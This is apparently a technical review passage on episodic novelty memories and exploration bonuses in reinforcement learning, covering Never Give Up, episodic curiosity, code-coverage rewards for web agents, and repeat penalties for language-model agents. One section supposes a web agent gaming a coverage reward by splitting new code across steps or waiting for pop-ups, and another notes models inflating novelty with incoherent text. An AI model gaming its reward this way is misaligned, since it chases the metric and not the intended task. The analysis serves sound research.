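When Never Give Up's memory is full, each new embedding replaces the oldest one. Suppose the memory has M slots and the agent repeatedly walks a loop of L steps. If L is no greater than M, every place on the second lap has an exact match in memory, and with the Atari settings the agent earns a reward of about 1 per step. If L is greater than M by even one step, the algorithm deletes each match before the agent returns to that place, so on every lap the agent earns about 30 per step, the same as it would for visiting new places.

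The memory can't fill up within an Atari episode. Badia and colleagues gave it 30,000 slots and ended episodes after 30 minutes of play, which is 27,000 steps at 15 actions a second, so the algorithm never has to delete anything. In Random Disco Maze the memory had only 5,000 slots, but the maze has 441 squares, including walls, so an agent that walks 5,000 steps must cross the same squares many times.

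Episodic curiosity has a much smaller memory, which holds 200 images in an episode of 1,800 steps. Once it is full, each new image replaces a random old one, so an image survives n replacements with probability (199/200)ⁿ, which is 37% for 200 replacements and 8% for 500. An image lasts 200 replacements on average, and would last exactly 200 if the oldest were always deleted first. Deleting the oldest first would make a whole loop new again once each lap added more than 200 images, whereas with random replacement the forgotten share of the loop grows gradually with its length.

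Coverage without a task reward hardly changed when Savinov and colleagues varied the size of the memory. Agents covered 447 cells with 100 slots, 475 with 200, 459 with 350 and 452 with 500. A smaller memory loses images faster, with 13% surviving 200 replacements in a memory of 100 and 67% in a memory of 500. If agents were exploiting this loss, they should have explored much less with the smaller memories. On the "Very Sparse" task, only the smallest memory clearly lowered the score.

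The 90th percentile may be part of the reason. A larger memory keeps old images for longer, but more images must also match a place before it counts as known, about 50 out of 500 compared with 10 out of 100. The novelty filter also matters because it can spread 200 replacements over far more than 200 steps. The images that discourage an agent from turning straight back are recent, and 90% of them remain in memory after 20 replacements.

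For the simulated ant, Savinov and colleagues used a memory with 1,000 slots for episodes of at most 1,000 steps, so it couldn't overflow. They also replaced the percentile with the tenth-highest score, so ten nearby images are enough to make a place count as familiar, however many other images the memory holds.

### Keeping the memory for three episodes

Emptying the memory after every episode can stop an agent from trying alternatives. Each level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors. Opening a door earns 300 points and uses up a key, but the agent needs two keys for the pair of doors just before the final room. An agent that uses its keys early gets points immediately but never finishes the level. After each reset, the doors it usually opens look new again.

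Badia and colleagues emptied the memory only after every third episode in the version of their agent with hand-made features. The agent then used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes, because repeating an earlier one earned a smaller bonus. It averaged 14,660 points in the first episode after a wipe and 34,040 in the third, with a spread of 9,835, and it consistently reached the second level in the third episode. Both averages come from the same policy with the same features, so the contents of the memory are the most likely cause of the difference.

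With the learned embedding, the agent did not vary its choice of doors. Badia and colleagues presume that the number of keys affected that embedding too little for two situations to count as different. A longer memory can't discourage an agent from repeating a choice that the embedding barely encodes.

Overflow is also possible again over three episodes. If each lasts more than 10,000 steps, or about 11 minutes, the memory's 30,000 slots fill up before the third episode ends.

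### Code coverage that never resets

In *Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals*, Tian, Weng and colleagues (2026) use a method called JAMEL to train a language-model agent to explore web applications such as shops, travel sites and office software. They require that a state never count as new again after the agent has visited it. Otherwise, they argue, the agent could cycle through a few states and keep collecting reward.

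JAMEL measures novelty by code coverage, which programmers normally use to check how much of a program their tests have run. After each action, the algorithm counts the lines, branches, statements and functions of the application's JavaScript that have run at least once. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the total has risen and 0 otherwise. A session consists of several episodes, and the browser returns to the start page after each. The coverage record carries over, so for the novelty reward the whole session is in effect one long episode, and reopening a menu in a later episode earns nothing.

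Tian and colleagues used the reward to select training examples, not to train the policy by trial and error. A general-purpose language model first explored 86 applications with its full history in the prompt. They cut off each episode after its last rewarded step and discarded episodes without a reward. They then fine-tuned their own model to reproduce the remaining actions, using about 24,000 examples. These include every unrewarded step before an episode's last rewarded one, so the model also learned from some wasted clicks.

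The policy needs a record of what it has already tried. A frozen network compresses each past observation and action into a single vector, and the policy receives all these vectors together with the current page. Tian and colleagues tested the agent for 50 steps on each of 10 applications not used in training. The maximum score was 50.

| Agent | History the policy receives | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
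| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with screenshots | Full | 20.9 |
| JAMEL | Full, one vector per step | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, text only | Full | 19.9 |
| MAI-UI | Reformatted for each model | 8.4 |
| Mobile-Agent-v3.5 | Recent steps and summaries | 5.9 |

JAMEL nearly matched the Gemini agents while reading about 2,100 tokens per step, compared with their 38,000 to 47,000. MAI-UI and Mobile-Agent-v3.5 stopped finding new code early. Tian and colleagues suggest that these two agents prune their history and so lose track of what they have done.

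That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. JAMEL was the only agent fine-tuned on exploration in this benchmark, and Tian and colleagues did not test it with a shortened memory. They also describe MAI-UI as storing its complete history before reformatting it, so pruning may not be MAI-UI's main handicap.

Code coverage handles a noisy television well. A page that shows random photographs runs the same code for each one, so only the first can earn a reward, unless the page keeps loading new code. For the same reason, coverage doesn't reward differences in content. The second product page in a shop probably runs the same code as the first, so an agent searching the catalogue for a rare item gets no novelty reward along the way. Coverage also doesn't reward new combinations of familiar actions. If the agent has already used a discount code and changed a delivery address,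 doing both in one order earns nothing unless the combination triggers new code.

An agent can't keep earning this reward by returning to the same states. If the program is fixed, the total reward is also limited, because each reward requires some code to run for the first time. But the agent earns 1 whether a step runs one new line or a thousand, so it can earn more by spreading new code over several steps. GoBI agents with a reward of this form learned to add only a little to their memory at a time. A web agent might similarly enter an invalid phone number and then an invalid postcode, so that the code for each error message runs on a separate step. It might also wait for timed pop-ups, which run new code without any action from the agent.

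Nobody has reported such behaviour in JAMEL, which learned by imitation and had little chance to discover it. Tian and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a next step, which would optimise the agent much more strongly for the reward. They did observe the agent wasting effort in the shopping application Pinduoduo, where it kept clicking on items blocked by a pop-up window.

### Charging for repeats

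Language-model agents often get stuck repeating an action that has already failed. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the agent for this instead of rewarding novelty. The algorithm stores every distinct observation from the current episode. If the latest observation exactly matches an earlier one, the agent receives a penalty equal to 1/40 of the reward for success.

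If all episodes had the same length, this penalty would rank behaviours exactly as a bonus of 1/40 for each new observation would, because the two differ by a constant at every step. The constant matters when success ends the episode. An agent with the bonus could earn more reward by opening ten more cupboards before finishing the task, while an agent with the penalty gains nothing by waiting. An agent that hasn't found the goal would still prefer a television with endless new text to an old room, because new text avoids the penalty.

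Dupty and colleagues trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Each episode allows up to 50 steps. Any action that is impossible in the current situation produces the reply "Nothing happens." Every such reply after the first in an episode incurs a penalty, whichever action caused it.

To isolate the effect, they trained one agent with the penalty and one without it, using the same settings for 100 training steps:

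| Measure, in unseen scenes | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Observations that repeated an earlier one | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Distinct locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Episodes in which the agent found the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |

Each setting had only one training run, but all these measures changed in the expected direction, and the results in familiar scenes were similar. After 300 training steps, the agent with the penalty succeeded in 94.0% of tasks, compared with 90.6% for the best earlier method. A penalty of 1/100 of the success reward made no difference, and a penalty of 1/10 made training unstable.

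The evidence is weaker for WebShop, a simulated online shop. The success rate was 78.3%, compared with 67.1% for the best earlier method, but repetition was only slightly lower, at 40.8% of steps against 43.3% for an agent trained with another method. Dupty and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with and without the penalty on WebShop, so the improvement may have had other causes.

Dupty and colleagues argue that exact matching is safe because the agent controls its actions but not the text it gets back, so it can avoid the penalty only by reaching a different state. This is true in ALFWorld, where the same state always produces the same text. A step counter like MiniHack's would make every observation new, so the penalty would never apply. They acknowledge that environments with noisy or free-form text need a similarity measure instead.

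The argument also fails if the algorithm measures the novelty of the model's own writing, because the model then controls the source of the novelty. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that a model can raise some novelty scores by producing incoherent text. *ExTra* (2026) avoids rewarding nonsense by giving the bonus only for correct answers. It compares each answer with a memory of earlier answers to the same prompt, so the model gains by finding another way to solve the problem.

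### Searching without seeing the memory

Dupty and colleagues' penalty depends on every observation in the episode, but the model's prompt includes only the most recent ones. The model can therefore lose reward for returning to a cupboard when its earlier observation of that cupboard is no longer in the prompt.

When the novelty memory is hidden, a policy with no record of its own past choices is limited in how well it can pursue an episodic bonus. Suppose a junction leads to ten corridors, each with a bonus for the first visit, and the agent returns to the junction after every trip. An agent that remembers its choices explores all ten corridors in ten trips. An agent that acts only on the current image does best by choosing at random, and it explores 6.5 corridors on average. If it always takes its most probable action, it walks down the same corridor ten times.

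Savinov and colleagues gave their policies no memory of this kind because recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step, are harder to tune. The policies were image networks that acted on what the agent could see. The agents still explored well, perhaps because habits such as following a corridor to its end need little memory. In their conclusion, Savinov and colleagues proposed letting the policy use the novelty memory when choosing actions.

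Never Give Up gives the policy a little information about the novelty memory. Badia and colleagues point out that a bonus that depends on hidden history makes learning harder, because the same action in the same place can earn different amounts. Their policy is therefore recurrent and also receives the previous bonus as an input. It can infer from a sudden drop in the bonus that it has returned to a place it already visited, but only after it arrives.

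In *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a short tip after each attempt, such as which rooms it searched without finding a green wire. On some later steps, its prompt includes up to ten relevant tips. A separate list of states determines a novelty bonus of 1/n, where n is the number of similar earlier states. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, the full method averaged 75.9 points, compared with 33.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues show that the bonus keeps the policy's actions more varied, but that result doesn't measure how much of the higher score came from the bonus and how much from the tips.

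### Six policies with the same bonus

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested how much a policy's own memory matters. They combined E3B, NovelD and no bonus with six policy networks, one of which had no memory, and ran each combination ten times. The bonus algorithm used only the observations, not the policy's memory, so differences between the networks come from how well each could use the same kind of signal.

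In the MysteryPath task, an invisible path leads to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same until the end of the episode. The agent has to find the safe squares by trial and error and remember them. The table gives success rates for two task rewards. The first is only for reaching the goal, and the second adds 0.1 for each step of progress along the path.

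| Policy network | Goal only, no bonus | Goal only, E3B | Progress, no bonus | Progress, E3B | Progress, NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

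When only the goal earned a reward, E3B more than tripled the success rates of RetNet and GatedDeltaNet, two recent designs, but barely helped the older GRU and LSTM networks. Changing the bonus weight did not help GRU. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus makes an agent discover the safe squares, but the agent benefits only if its network can remember them.

E3B lowered the success rate of the agent without memory to zero. In these tests the agents always took their most probable action, so an agent without memory that falls once will probably repeat the same fall until time runs out. Its occasional successes without a bonus were presumably on paths where its usual actions happened to work. A bonus that draws it towards other squares would change those actions without any benefit.

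A weaker memory is enough when there is less to remember. In a second task, the agent had to look at an object near the start of a corridor and choose the matching one at the end. GRU, LSTM and RetNet scored about 0.50 without a bonus, no better than guessing, and between 0.91 and 0.98 with E3B. In a third task, the agent saw a sequence of symbols on a fixed schedule and had to repeat it backwards. Exploring couldn't reveal anything in that task, and neither bonus made a substantial difference.

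The progress reward already taught the agents to follow the path, and the two columns for that reward show that E3B lowered the success rate of four of the five networks with memory. NovelD did less harm and helped GatedDeltaNet. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to NovelD's first-visit condition, since E3B gives some bonus at every step.

Other experiments used task rewards that discouraged exploration without changing the best policy. One subtracted 1/128 for each step off the path. Without a bonus, every agent learned to stay on squares it knew to be safe and never reached the goal. Another gave a tiny reward for re-entering familiar squares. Although an agent could earn at most about 0.16 this way after discounting, compared with 1 for the goal, the success rates of the networks with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07. In both cases the agents got stuck because of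 the task reward, and an episodic bonus helped them explore again, with E3B bringing RetNet's success rate back up to 0.55.

With E3B on, each network with memory scored almost the same under all four task rewards. RetNet scored 0.55 to 0.61, GatedDeltaNet 0.58 to 0.65, and GRU 0.17 or 0.18. This suggests that the bonus influenced what these agents learned far more than the task reward did, even at a weight of only 0.03. Malegaonkar and colleagues then raised the weight to 0.1 for the two networks that had responded most to the bonus, with one run each. Neither agent was reaching the goal after 5 million steps.
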